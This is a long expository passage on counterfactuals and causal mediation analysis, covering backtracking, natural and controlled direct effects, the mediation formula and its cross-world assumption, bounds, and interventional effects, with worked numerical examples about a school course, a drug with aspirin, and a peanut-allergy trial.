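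Schaffer's rule brings back Goodman's circle in a new form, because Lewis wanted to explain causation through counterfactuals and the rule makes counterfactuals rely on causal independence. Schaffer accepts this because he thinks each concept can illuminate the other without strictly defining it. A structural causal model avoids the circle by taking causal relations as given. It therefore can't explain what causation is, but the school doesn't need that explanation.

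### From the coin to the projects

Applied to the student, whose background terms u and v are both zero, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that she took the course. Something must have gone differently, and the least we can change is whatever decided her enrolment.
2. Her free time and prior knowledge do not depend on enrolment, so u and v stay at zero.
3. The equation M = 2 + 3X + u also stays. It describes how students respond to the course, and that does not change because one more student takes it.
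4. With X = 1 and u = 0, the equation gives five projects.
5. A student with X = 1, u = 0 and two projects contradicts the equation. To produce her, someone has to intervene a second time, on the projects.
6. So the score of 20 belongs to a different supposition, that she took the course *and* did only two projects.

The third step is the one to question in a real case, because it is an assumption about the school. For example, a course that takes over the only workshop may change how all students work.

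Kment's rule gives the same result. The student did two projects partly because she was not on the course. In a world where she takes it, her doing two projects would need some other explanation, so a match on the number of projects does not count toward that world's similarity to the actual one. A match on her background terms does count, because those terms have no explanation within the model.

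A conditional can coherently suppose two things at once. If you had missed the bus, you would have been late, but if you had missed the bus and taken a taxi, you would have been on time. Both can be true, because adding a clause to the supposition can change which possible worlds are closest. Likewise, the student's 29 and 20 are both correct, and the 20 is an error only when someone computes it under both suppositions but reports it as the result of the first alone.

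### The composition rule

Fixing the mediator and letting it respond turn out to be closely related. The link is the composition rule:

Y(x) = Y(x, M(x))

Setting the feature to x and leaving the mediator alone gives the same outcome as setting the feature to x and also setting the mediator to the value it would take in response. Peña (2026), in *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects*, builds this identity into the definition of Y(x). It holds in a structural causal model because the outcome's equation takes only the feature, the mediator and the background term as inputs, and their values are the same whether the mediator is set by its own equation or by a person.

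For the student, M(1) = 5, so Y(1) = Y(1, 5) = 29. An analyst can therefore freeze the projects and still get the full counterfactual, as long as she freezes them at five. The total effect is

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 29 − 14 = 15

The mediator has a different value in each term. The calculation that gave 6 put M(0), which is two, into both.

The rule assumes that setting the mediator has no side effects. It fails in the earlier case, where a student learns less from projects the school forces on her than from projects she chooses.

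### What the modeller has to know

To let everything downstream respond, an analyst must know what is downstream. Leaving a mediator out of the model is usually harmless, because its contribution becomes part of the arrow from the course to the score. The estimate goes wrong when the model includes a variable that she wrongly treats as unaffected. Suppose the course also leads students to drop private tutoring, which lowers their scores by five points. An analyst who updates the projects but holds tutoring fixed will report 29 instead of the correct 24.

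She also needs the right equation for each variable that moves. A student on the course with m projects scores 14 + 3m, so each project by which the analyst misjudges M(1) shifts her answer by three points:

| Assumed effect of the course on projects | Projects with the course | Predicted score | Predicted gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fewer | 1 | 17 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| One more | 3 | 23 | 9 |
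| Three more (correct) | 5 | 29 | 15 |
| Seven more | 9 | 41 | 27 |

The second row shows the calculation with projects held at two. If an analyst wants the total effect but holds a mediator fixed because she doesn't trust her equation for it, she is assuming that the course has no effect on projects. A rough estimate would serve her better as long as it puts M(1) between two and eight projects. Outside that range, as in the first and last rows, holding projects at two would have been better.

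Some errors in the equation cannot be detected from the data. Suppose that students who would do many projects on their own do fewer when they take the course, because it covers what they wanted to learn. Without the course a student does 2 + u projects, as before, but with it she does 5 − u. If each value of u is as common as its negative, a lottery for the course would produce the same distributions of projects and scores in each group under both equations. But the equations imply different effects for individual students. For the classmate with u = 2 and v = −1, the course raises the score by 17 points under the original equation. Under the new one, she would do three projects and score 22, a gain of only 5.

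This is why, as *Backtracking Counterfactuals* notes, calculating the probabilities of such counterfactuals requires full knowledge of the causal laws, which is hard to get. The average total effect is 15 under both equations, and we can estimate it with a lottery, without any equation for projects.

### When context holds something fixed

Lewis himself gave one reply to the argument. He thought counterfactuals are vague and that context settles what we hold constant. Lewis wrote that we can say Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command in Korea, or that he would have used catapults, but not both together. Which we can say depends on whether we hold constant the weapons of the 1950s or Caesar's own knowledge in that conversation.

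A head teacher in a school with room for two projects per student can correctly say "if she had taken the course, she would have scored 20", because everyone at the meeting knows about the workshop and fills in the unstated condition about it. The case for letting mediators respond therefore establishes only a default. The default still matters because conclusions reach readers who lack that context. Someone who reads in a journal that the course adds six points will take the sentence in its ordinary sense, so the writer has to state the condition about the workshop.

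### Net and component effects

Christopher Hitchcock made a different reply in "A Tale of Two Effects" (2001). He distinguishes a cause's net effect, the overall difference it makes, from its component effect along one route, which we find by holding the other routes fixed. He considers both to be real causal relations and thinks it is pointless to argue about which one is the true effect.

The contraceptive pill is a natural test case. In the invented figures used earlier, the pill cuts one town's pregnancy rate from 30% to 10%, and its two effects on thrombosis cancel, so there are 40 cases per 100,000 women with or without it. An investigator who looked only at the total effect would find that the pill has no effect on thrombosis. But the pill gives some women in the town clots and spares others the clots that pregnancy would have caused.

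Hitchcock seems right about this, and nothing in the argument from Goodman to Kment contradicts him, because that argument is about which conditional a number corresponds to. A woman in this town with a typical chance of pregnancy needs the net effect to know how the pill will change her own risk, while a doctor needs the component effect to explain why a patient on the pill has a clot.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) goes further by making holding things fixed part of a definition. On his account, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold every other variable in the set at some value. X is a total cause of Y if an intervention on X alone would change Y. In the town where the effects cancel, the pill is a direct cause of thrombosis but, at the level of the town's rate, not a total cause.

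Woodward's definition of a direct cause doesn't justify routinely holding mediators fixed, though it is sometimes cited for that purpose. He holds the other variables fixed by further interventions, as the fifth step of the argument requires. The definition is for deciding whether to draw an arrow from the course to the score. To work out what would have happened to a student who took the course, we need his definition of a total cause, which involves an intervention on the course alone.

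### Keeping the laws and changing the background

If everything that happens follows from the laws and the background conditions, then for something else to have happened, one or the other must have been different. Lewis let the laws differ, as every calculation so far has done. Some philosophers object to breaking a law and prefer the backtracking reading mentioned earlier, which changes the background conditions instead.

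We do sometimes reason this way. In an example that Lewis borrowed, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepted that this argument can persuade us for a while, but he thought we soon go back to assuming the quarrel happened. He also thought that phrases like "would have to have been" mark the unusual reading.

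*Backtracking Counterfactuals* turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure. Its main example has three variables, which we can call A, B and C, with background terms a, b and c:

A = a

B = A + b

C = A + B + c

Suppose A = a, B = A + b and C = A + B + c, and we observe A = 1, B = 2 and C = 2, so a = 1, b = 1 and c = −1. We want to know what C would have been if B had been 3. An intervention on B leaves A at 1 and gives C = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If we instead keep all three laws and change only a and b, they must add up to 3, and infinitely many pairs do. For example, a = 1 and b = 2 gives C = 3 again, a = 2 and b = 1 gives C = 4, and a = b = 1.5 gives C = 3.5.

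To choose among these we need a rule for how readily each background term changes, called a backtracking conditional. In the example, each term has a normal distribution centred on its actual value. If r is the variance for a divided by the variance for b, the expected value of C is 3 + r/(1 + r). When both terms change equally readily, r is 1 and the answer is 3.5. When a hardly ever changes, r is close to zero and the answer approaches 3, the value an intervention gives. Data do not generally determine r. *Transporting the Past* (2026) covers the case where several background states fit the same observation and the rule has to be applied to a distribution of them.

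The student's model has no law for enrolment, so backtracking needs one. Suppose that keener students enrol, and that a student keen enough to enrol would have u = 1 and v = 2. Or suppose that she has to start caring for a relative, can no longer study with friends, and enrols to make up for it. She now has less time for projects and less sleep, so that u = −3 and v = −2. Her results under each supposition are:

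| Supposition | Projects | Score | Gain over 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone enrols her | 5 | 29 | 15 |
| Someone enrols her and holds her to two projects | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| She enrols because she is keener | 6 | 34 | 20 |
| She enrols because she has become a carer | 2 | 18 | 4 |

In the last row she takes the course and does two projects without any causal law being broken. Peña calls the average change in cases like this a backtracking direct effect, and splits it into the direct effect of the feature under the new circumstances, here 6, and the effect of the new circumstances alone, here −2. The gain of 20 in the third row splits similarly into a total effect of 16 for the keener student and the 4 points she would have gained from being keener without the course.

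Peña gives the example of a company whose employees may start to work from home. If managers order them to, the company needs to know the ordinary effects. If it subsidises childcare or home offices and some employees then choose to switch, their circumstances have changed along with their place of work, and a backtracking effect includes both changes. This effect depends on the policy, because each policy changes different people's circumstances in different ways. Peña regards this as an advantage, since the company can compare policies before it adopts one. But each figure is an average over the employees who respond in the specified way, so it leaves out the policy's effects on everyone else.

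Backtracking does not generally justify keeping mediators at their old values. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) looks for the smallest change in the background that makes the supposition true. If whatever determines enrolment is unrelated to u and v, then u and v stay the same, and the student does five projects and scores 29. In *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, de Aguas and Jullum (2026) worry that unrestricted backtracking lets too much vary, including terms unrelated to the supposition. They let the modeller choose which background terms may change and fix the rest. They also warn that fixing a background term is not the same as keeping a downstream variable at its observed value. With u fixed, projects still rise from two to five when enrolment changes, whereas keeping projects at the observed two blocks any effect of enrolment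 that passes through them.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes how to move gradually from allowing backtracking to forbidding it, by fixing more and more variables. People appear to choose between backtracking and intervening according to the question. In experiments by Gerstenberg and colleagues (2013), participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a hypothetical event, and mostly did not when asked about its effects. Woodward likewise holds that backtracking suits diagnosis, where we ask how the past would have had to differ, and that it does not compete with the counterfactuals we use to ask whether one thing causes another.

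The objection that interventions require miracles is also much weaker in practice. A head teacher can sign an enrolment form without breaking any law of nature. She is just missing from the model, in which enrolment depends only on the student.

Backtracking has a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what difference a feature makes. Its answers depend only on which values go with which background conditions, so models with different causal arrows can give identical answers. Suppose that in one school keen students enrol in a course, and the course then leads them to do projects. In another, keenness leads students both to enrol and to do projects, and the course has no effect on projects. On the backtracking reading, a student in either school who skipped the course would have done more projects if she had taken it. But if both head teachers enrolled everyone, projects would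 increase only in the first school.

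## Giving the mediator the value it would have had

A school that caps projects at two imposes one number on every student, including those who would have done four. In 1992 James Robins and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland described a different direct effect, which is what the feature does to each person when her mediator keeps the value it would have had without the feature. They called this the pure direct effect. Pearl adopted the definition in 2001 but called the effect the natural direct effect, which is now the more common name.

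The definition uses a nested counterfactual, which is one counterfactual inside another. Y(x, M(x′)) is the outcome when someone sets the feature to x and the mediator to the value it would have taken if the feature had been x′, which can differ from x.

### Four scores for one student

The first student did two projects without the course and would have done five with it, so M(0) = 2 and M(1) = 5. As in the experiment with two lotteries, she would score 14 with two projects and 20 with five if she did not take the course, and 20 and 29 if she did.

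People often describe the method as giving the mediator "the value it would have had", but this is ambiguous unless they say under which value of the feature. Pairing the course with M(1) gives 29, which equals Y(1) by the composition rule, while pairing it with M(0) gives 20. Two analysts can therefore both claim to use the mediator's natural value when one let the mediator respond to the course and the other held it fixed.

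The natural direct effect uses M(0):

Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0) = 20 − 14 = 6

The natural indirect effect leaves the feature as it was and moves only the mediator:

Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0) = 20 − 14 = 6

This is the indirect effect, which controlled effects could not provide. The student never takes the course, so it cannot affect her score directly. Her score rises only because she does the five projects that the course would have led her to do.

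Both effects are 6 only by coincidence. The classmate with more free time would do four projects without the course and seven with it. Without the course, she would score 17 with four projects and 23 with seven. With the course, she would score 25 and 34. Her natural direct effect is therefore 25 − 17 = 8, and her natural indirect effect is 23 − 17 = 6. The controlled direct effect with projects set at two is 6 points for both students. Her natural direct effect is larger because she keeps her own four projects, and the course makes each project worth one more point. For any student, the natural direct effect is 6 + u.

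Most of the trouble with natural effects comes from that u, which stands for what each student would have done without the course.

### Where the interaction goes

The student's two natural effects add up to 12, but her total effect is 15. The other three points come from the interaction. The course makes each project worth one more point and also leads her to do three more projects, so she gets these three points only if both happen.

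We can make the parts add up by changing one thing at a time, but the split then depends on the order:

| Order of changes | Direct route | Through projects | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Course first, then projects | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Projects first, then course | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Each change on its own | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Nabi and Benkeser (2026) set out both orders in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* and note that the two orders generally give different parts when the feature and the mediator interact. Nothing about the student favours one order over the other.

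Pearl's natural indirect effect is 6 for this student, but *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) uses the same name for Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), which is 9. One study could therefore report that projects account for 40% of the course's effect and another that they account for 60%, from the same data and under the same label. *The Causal Mediation Formula* (Pearl, 2011) separates a "sufficient" from a "necessary" reading of a mediated effect. Without the course, the extra projects would be sufficient to produce 6 of the 15 points. They are necessary for 9, because the course would add only 6 without them. A careful researcher would report the 6 points from the course alone, the 6 from the extra projects alone, and the 3 that require both.

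Few people noticed the problem for decades because they used linear models without interactions. Without the product term, the student's direct effect of 4 and indirect effect of 6 add up to the total effect in either order. The usual method, associated with a 1986 paper by Baron and Kenny, was to regress the outcome on the feature, regress it again with the mediator included, and call the drop in the feature's coefficient the indirect effect. Another method multiplies the feature's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome. The two methods agree in a linear model, which made them look trustworthy.

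They also agree when they are wrong. Suppose a school enrols half its students by lottery, u and v are unrelated, and a researcher fits the usual regression, which leaves out the interaction in the original model. A project is worth three points to enrolled students and two to the others, so her regression gives 2.5. The course adds three projects, so she reports an indirect effect of 7.5 and a direct effect of 7.5. If the school had enrolled 80% of its students, the regression would have given 2.8 points per project, an indirect effect of 8.4 and a direct effect of 6.6, even though the course works the same way in both cases.

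### The patient who takes aspirin only when treated

The natural and controlled effects come apart completely for Pearl's patient whose drug works only in combination with aspirin, once we add that she takes aspirin if and only if she is on the drug, because it gives her headaches. Write 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery:

- The total effect is 1. On the drug she takes aspirin and recovers, and off it she does not.
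- The controlled direct effect, as before, depends on the level of aspirin: 0 without it and 1 with it.
- The natural direct effect is 0. Without the drug she takes no aspirin, and with the drug and no aspirin she does not recover.
- The natural indirect effect is also 0, if aspirin does nothing for her without the drug.

The total effect is entirely interaction, so someone who saw only the two natural effects might conclude that the drug does nothing for her, although it cures her.

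Pearl imagines that the manufacturer wants to remove the drug's side effect and asks whether the drug would still work. For this patient, the direct effect of zero correctly implies that it would not, because without the headaches she would stop taking aspirin. No controlled effect can answer the question for the whole population, because a controlled effect puts every patient on the same dose of aspirin. Some patients take aspirin for other reasons and would continue to do so. The natural direct effect allows for this by giving each patient the dose they would have taken without the drug.

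Pearl's other examples also involve cutting a path without fixing a variable. A firm considering concealing a decision from a competitor needs to know the decision's natural direct effect, which excludes the competitor's reaction. If the firm is considering a bluff, so that the competitor reacts to a decision the firm has not taken, it needs to know the natural indirect effect.

### The mediation formula

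Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)), because the mediator of a person who has the feature takes the value M(1), not M(0). Pearl showed in 2001 that, given enough assumptions, its average can still be computed from ordinary data. In the derivation, which has four steps, E(·) is an average and P(·) is a probability.

1. Sort people by the mediator value they would have had without the feature, and average over the groups:

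   E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] · P(M(0) = m)

   This is arithmetic.

2. Replace E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] with E[Y(1, m)]. This is correct if Y(1, m) is independent of M(0). In other words, people who would have had the value m *without* the feature respond to the feature combined with m in the same way as everyone else. The literature calls this the cross-world assumption, because M(0) belongs to a world without the feature and Y(1, m) to a world with it.

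3. Replace E[Y(1, m)] with E(Y | X = 1, m), the average outcome among people who actually have the feature and the value m. For this, the feature and the outcome must have no common cause, and neither must the mediator and the outcome. A lottery for the feature guarantees only the part about the feature.

4. Replace P(M(0) = m) with P(m | X = 0), the share of people without the feature who have the value m. Here the feature and the mediator must have no common cause, which a lottery for the feature also guarantees.

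Steps 3 and 4 also rely on consistency, meaning that a person who has X = 1 and M = m shows the outcome Y(1, m), however she came to have those values. Nabi and Benkeser also list positivity, which requires every value of the mediator to occur both with and without the feature, so that there are people to compare. If there are common causes that the feature does not affect, such as age, a researcher who has measured them can apply the steps among people who share the same values and then average the results.

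Subtracting the average outcome of people without the feature gives the mediation formula:

Natural direct effect = Σₘ [E(Y | X = 1, m) − E(Y | X = 0, m)] · P(m | X = 0)

The square bracket is the controlled direct effect at m. The formula averages these controlled effects, weighting each by how common m is among people without the feature. The natural indirect effect has a matching formula, which keeps the outcomes of people without the feature and changes the weights:

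Natural indirect effect = Σₘ E(Y | X = 0, m) · [P(m | X = 1) − P(m | X = 0)]

Suppose that a trial assigns a drug by lottery, and that some patients take aspirin even without the drug:

| | Share taking aspirin | Recovery without aspirin | Recovery with aspirin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No drug | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Drug | 60% | 45% | 70% |

Overall, 42% of untreated patients and 60% of treated patients recover, so the total effect is 18 percentage points. The drug adds 5 points without aspirin and 20 points with it. Since 20% of untreated patients take aspirin, the natural direct effect is 5 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 8 points. The natural indirect effect is 40 × (0.4 − 0.8) + 50 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 4 points, and the remaining 6 points are interaction. If the manufacturer removed the headaches and changed nothing else, the formula predicts that 50% of patients on the new version would recover, compared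 with 60% on the old one.

### An assumption that no experiment on the drug and aspirin can check

The calculation is weakest at its second step, which assumes that patients who take aspirin anyway would recover on the drug with aspirin at the same 70% rate as patients in general. Suppose instead that all of these habitual users would recover, but only 62.5% of the others. The general rate is still 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 70%. The share of patients who would recover on the drug while keeping their old aspirin habits is now 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 100 = 56%, so the natural direct effect is 14 points instead of 8.

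Researchers cannot tell these cases apart with a trial. If they randomize only the drug, they learn how many patients take aspirin without the drug and how many recover on it. If they also randomize aspirin, they learn that 70% of patients given both recover. But they never learn which of those patients would have taken aspirin if untreated, since each patient is in only one group.

*Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) describes a direct test in which researchers would withhold the treatment, record the mediator, return each person to her original state, and then give the treatment while setting the mediator to the recorded value. A doctor could perhaps come close to this with a mild recurring illness. It is impossible when the outcome is death, and a student who has taken an exam cannot go back to not having studied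 for it.

In the student's model, M(0) is 2 + u and Y(1, m) is 14 + 3m + v, so M(0) and Y(1, m) are unrelated if u and v are. Pearl's approach justifies the assumption that they are unrelated in the same way, by using structural models whose background terms are independent. Robins's rival class of models assumes independence only among quantities that belong to the same setting of the feature, such as M(1) and Y(1, m). Robins and Richardson construct a case in which Pearl's kind of model correctly predicts every experiment on the feature and the mediator but gets the natural direct effect wrong, so such experiments could not reveal the mistake.

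People disagree about how much this matters. Wang and colleagues argue that assumptions of this kind weaken the link between experiments and causal inference, because researchers cannot test them even when they assign the treatment at random. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, recalls that researchers neglected natural effects for nine years after 1992 because experiments could not measure them. He thinks this was a mistake, and that the assumptions behind the formula are not very different from the assumption of no common causes that researchers make all the time.

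Pearl is right that an observational study has to assume a good deal anyway. Still, assigning the feature and the mediator by lottery can, at least in principle, replace the ordinary assumption but not the cross-world one. Robins and Richardson agree with the critics only in part. They point out that many experiments that could answer ordinary causal questions are unethical or infeasible, so the line between testable and untestable claims is less sharp in practice than it looks.

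### How the assumption can fail

Realistic violations are hard to think of, because they have to arise between two situations that never occur together. Andrews and Didelez give an example about knee replacement. Surgery may improve older people's quality of life partly by letting them walk faster, so walking speed is the mediator. Suppose some people carry a gene that damages the knee joint and makes surgical wounds scar badly. Without surgery, the gene slows their walking but causes no scars. With surgery, it causes scars but no longer affects their walking, because the new joint is artificial.

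Among people without surgery, then, the gene affects walking speed but has no other effect on quality of life, whereas among people with surgery it affects quality of life but not walking speed. Neither group has an ordinary common cause of the mediator and the outcome, so the third step of the derivation holds. But the gene influences both M(0), walking speed without surgery, and Y(1, m), quality of life after surgery, so the second step fails.

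No one has found a gene with exactly these properties, but Andrews and Didelez argue that one is plausible, since studies have separately linked genes to walking speed and to scarring. They also computed the formula's error under 327,680 combinations of assumed effect strengths, with quality of life either high or low, or measured on a continuous scale. On the high-or-low version, the error in the natural direct effect never exceeded about 4 percentage points, but it could still be large relative to the effect. In one case the true effect was −5.5 points and the formula gave −1.7. On the continuous scale the error reached about three standard deviations of the unexplained variation. The errors were worst when the gene changed how surgery and walking speed combine. These figures all depend on one invented mechanism, so they show that the error can be serious but give little idea of how often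 it is.

The assumption is sufficient for the formula but not necessary. If the direct effect on each person is the same at every level of the mediator, their natural and controlled direct effects are equal, and two lotteries are enough to estimate the average. Petersen and colleagues give a weaker condition that also works, which is that the average direct effect at m is the same among people whose M(0) is m as in the whole population. The student's model satisfies this condition because the course adds 4 + m points for everyone, but the example with habitual aspirin users does not.

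Nabi and Benkeser look for settings in which researchers can observe in advance the mediator value that someone would have had. In one example, a programme chlorinates drinking water, and the mediator is faecal contamination at the household tap. Suppose that households with a source of contamination upstream always have contaminated taps unless the water is chlorinated, and that other households' taps are never contaminated. Then the presence of an upstream source, which researchers could record before the programme starts, gives M(0), the mediator's value without chlorination. They could check this in households without chlorination.

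In the drug trial, the equivalent would be a question at enrolment that perfectly identified the patients who would take aspirin if they were not given the drug. The doctors could then randomize both the drug and aspirin, measure the drug's effect with aspirin in those patients and without aspirin in the rest, and find out whether the natural direct effect is 8 or 14. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such markers are common. If the question were only mostly accurate, some doubt would remain.

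### When the feature changes a common cause

The second step also fails in a more ordinary situation, when the feature affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Suppose the course makes some students more enthusiastic, and enthusiasm, L, affects both the number of projects and the score. Sequential g-estimation can handle such a variable when the target is a controlled effect, but measuring L is not enough to identify a natural effect. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) lists this as one reason that identifying natural effects has been controversial in health research.

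In Y(1, M(0)), the student takes the course, so her score depends on her enthusiasm with the course, L(1). She does the projects she would have done without it, and these depend on her enthusiasm without it, L(0). We therefore need to know how L(0) and L(1) are related in the same student, but we observe only one of them for each student.

Suppose that 40% of students are enthusiastic without the course and 60% with it. Without the course, enthusiastic students do a project and the others do not. On the course, a student gains 10 points if she is enthusiastic and does a project, and nothing otherwise. The average of Y(1, M(0)), counted from a common baseline, is then 10 times the share of students who would be enthusiastic *both* with and without the course:

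| How the course changes enthusiasm | Enthusiastic either way | Average of Y(1, M(0)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It only ever adds enthusiasm | 40% | 4 points |
| Enthusiasm with the course is unrelated to enthusiasm without it | 24% | 2.4 points |
| It switches off the keen students and switches on the rest | 0% | 0 points |

In all three cases the researcher sees 40% in one group and 60% in the other. Her data therefore fit all three equally well, even if the background terms in every equation are independent, as Pearl's models require.

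Robins and Richardson examine extra assumptions that would determine the answer. One is that L(0) and L(1) are unrelated, as in the middle row. Another is that the feature never reverses the order of two people, so the one who is more enthusiastic without the course is at least as enthusiastic as the other with it. In this example, that gives the first row. The two assumptions lead to different formulas, and no data on these variables can show which is right. Robins and Richardson advise against adopting such assumptions just to get an answer. Linear models also hide this problem, because in them the feature changes L by the same amount for everyone, so L(1) is easy to work out from L(0).

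This failure should worry applied researchers more than the knee example, because most treatments change several variables, and one that changes early will often affect both a later mediator and the outcome.

### What the data show without the assumption

A researcher who drops the cross-world assumption but keeps the others can no longer calculate a single value for the natural direct effect. She can still calculate bounds, a range that must contain the effect.

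Without the drug, 80% of patients take no aspirin. On the drug and without aspirin, 45% of all patients would recover. These two groups must overlap in at least 25% of patients and can overlap in at most 45%. Likewise, the 20% who take aspirin without the drug and the 70% who would recover on both can overlap in anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. So between 25% and 65% would recover if they took the drug but used aspirin only if they would have without it. Subtracting the 42% who recover untreated puts the natural direct effect between −17 and +23 points. This range includes both the mediation formula's 8 and the 14 from the case of the habitual users.

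The range shrinks to a point if nobody would take aspirin without the drug, because everybody's M(0) is then the same. The natural direct effect then equals the controlled direct effect without aspirin, and the cross-world assumption is unnecessary. The range is widest when people differ a lot in whether they would have taken aspirin without the drug, which is also when researchers have most reason to prefer a natural effect to a controlled one.

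*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranges of this kind are valid, meaning they contain the true effect, but not always as narrow as they could be. This is because the method takes the best and worst case for each overlap separately, and those cases may not be able to occur together.

They applied such bounds to a trial that assigned infants at high risk of peanut allergy either to eat peanuts or to avoid them. Among the 530 children who began with a negative skin test, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts had the allergy at age five, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them. They asked how much of this 11.8-point gap did not come through a change in the immune system, which they measured by whether the ratio of two antibodies was above average. Under all the assumptions, the gap would be 6.6 points if every child had the antibody status she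 would have had by eating peanuts. Without the cross-world assumption, it could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 25 points. If the mediator and the outcome may also have unmeasured common causes, the range is −32.2 to 41.3 points.

The trial gives strong evidence that eating peanuts early prevents the allergy, but very little evidence about how much of the benefit comes through the antibodies. The cross-world assumption is only part of the reason, because dropping the assumption of no common causes widens the range much further. Breum and colleagues think this second assumption probably fails here, since both immune status and allergy depend on many environmental and biological factors. The researchers also measured the antibodies at the same age as they tested for the allergy, so they have to assume which influenced the other.

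Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting bounds whenever possible, even wide ones. A reader who sees an estimate of 8 points beside bounds of −17 to 23 can tell how much of the precision comes from the assumptions.

### How many people does each route harm?

Everything so far concerns averages, and an average benefit can conceal harm to some people. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, define direct harm as the share of people for whom Y(1, M(0)) is worse than Y(0), and indirect harm as the share for whom Y(1) is worse than Y(1, M(0)). They give an example in which each route harms half of the population and the treatment as a whole harms nobody. Here 1 is a good outcome and 0 a bad one, and the two groups are equally large:

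| | Y(0) | Y(1, M(0)) | Y(1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The direct effect is harmful in group 1 and beneficial in group 2, and in both groups the effect through the mediator cancels it.

Yan and colleagues keep the cross-world assumption, so they can work out how common each value of Y(1, M(0)) is in the population. They still get only ranges for the share of people harmed, because finding the exact share requires knowing two outcomes for the same person. If half of a population would do well with a treatment and half would do well without it, the treatment harms nobody when the two halves are the same people, and it harms half the population when they are entirely different people. Comparing people with similar baseline characteristics, such as age or income, narrows the ranges.

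They illustrate the method with Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered low-income families housing vouchers by lottery so that they could move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier analyses found that the programme improved adults' mental health on average. Taking neighbourhood poverty as the mediator and an index of psychological distress as the outcome, they estimate these shares of adults whom the voucher made worse off:

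| Route | Share harmed |
| --- | --- |
| Other than through neighbourhood poverty | 32% to 46% |
| Through neighbourhood poverty | 4% to 94% |
| Overall | 34% to 48% |

The range for harm through neighbourhood poverty is close to useless. The figure for direct harm looks more striking, and they put it at 27% or more even after allowing for sampling error. But a simpler estimator, which they consider less accurate, gave a lower limit of 12% from the same data, so the result depends heavily on how well the method predicts outcomes from people's baseline characteristics. The definition also counts any worsening of the index as harm, however slight.

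The voucher probably also creates the problem of the enthusiastic students. A family that uses it has to move. Moving changes how poor the neighbourhood is, and it can also separate adults from friends and relatives, which affects their mental health directly. The voucher therefore affects whether a family moves, which is a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. In that case the data do not determine how common each value of Y(1, M(0)) is, but the ranges for both routes take this as given.

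## Effects that an experiment could show

Some researchers refuse to use natural effects because no experiment on the feature and the mediator can deliberately produce Y(1, M(0)). They accept a causal quantity only if some possible experiment would reveal it, in the spirit of Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation". Pearl's own slogan was "Causation without manipulation? You bet!", as quoted by Chen and Lin (2025) in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*.

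Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, illustrate the gap with a college preparation programme that works partly by making high-school students more self-aware. To isolate that part, a researcher would like to compare the programme with a version that doesn't change self-awareness, but no such version exists. The two main replacements for natural effects each provide a comparison group of this kind, interventional effects by assigning mediator values at random and separable effects by splitting the feature into parts.

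### Drawing the mediator at random

Let G(x) be a value drawn at random from the distribution that the mediator would have in the group if everyone's feature were x. Researchers usually draw among people with the same baseline characteristics, such as age. The interventional effects are averages of these differences:

Interventional direct effect: Y(1, G(0)) − Y(0, G(0))

Interventional indirect effect: Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))

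A school could measure them as follows.

1. It assigns the course by lottery and records how many projects the students in each group do.
2. It writes the numbers from the no-course group on slips in one box, and those from the course group on slips in another.
3. It takes new students and assigns them by lottery to three groups. One takes the course and draws slips from the course box, one takes the course and draws from the no-course box, and one skips the course and draws from the no-course box.
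4. It makes every student do the number of projects on her slip, and compares the average scores.

A student who would have done four projects without the course may draw a slip assigning her one. The experiment doesn't require knowing how many she would have done, so the cross-world assumption is unnecessary. A researcher who has randomised only the course can also estimate these effects, but she must have measured the common causes of the mediator and the outcome.

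Random draws also work when the feature changes one of those common causes. In the earlier example of the enthusiastic students, the average of Y(1, M(0)) could be 0, 2.4 or 4 points, and the data fit all three values. If the school instead assigns projects at random to 40% of the students on the course, 60% of whom are enthusiastic, 24% of the students are enthusiastic and do a project. Each of them gains 10 points, so the average is 2.4 points in all three cases.

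### Why the parts can miss the total

By the composition rule, Y(1) equals Y(1, M(1)). It need not equal Y(1, G(1)), even on average, because a random draw changes who gets which value of the mediator. This matters when some people benefit more than others, but not in the student model, where a project is worth the same to everyone on the course.

The drug trial with habitual aspirin users is such a case, since the drug and aspirin together would cure all of those users but only 62.5% of the other patients. Suppose also that the habitual users, who are 20% of patients, keep taking aspirin while on the drug, and that headaches caused by the drug lead another 40% of patients to take aspirin.

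| Drug | Who takes aspirin | Share who recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Those who would without the drug (20%) | 42% |
| Yes | Those who would without the drug (20%) | 56% |
| Yes | A random 20% | 50% |
| Yes | Those who would on the drug (60%) | 63% |
| Yes | A random 60% | 60% |

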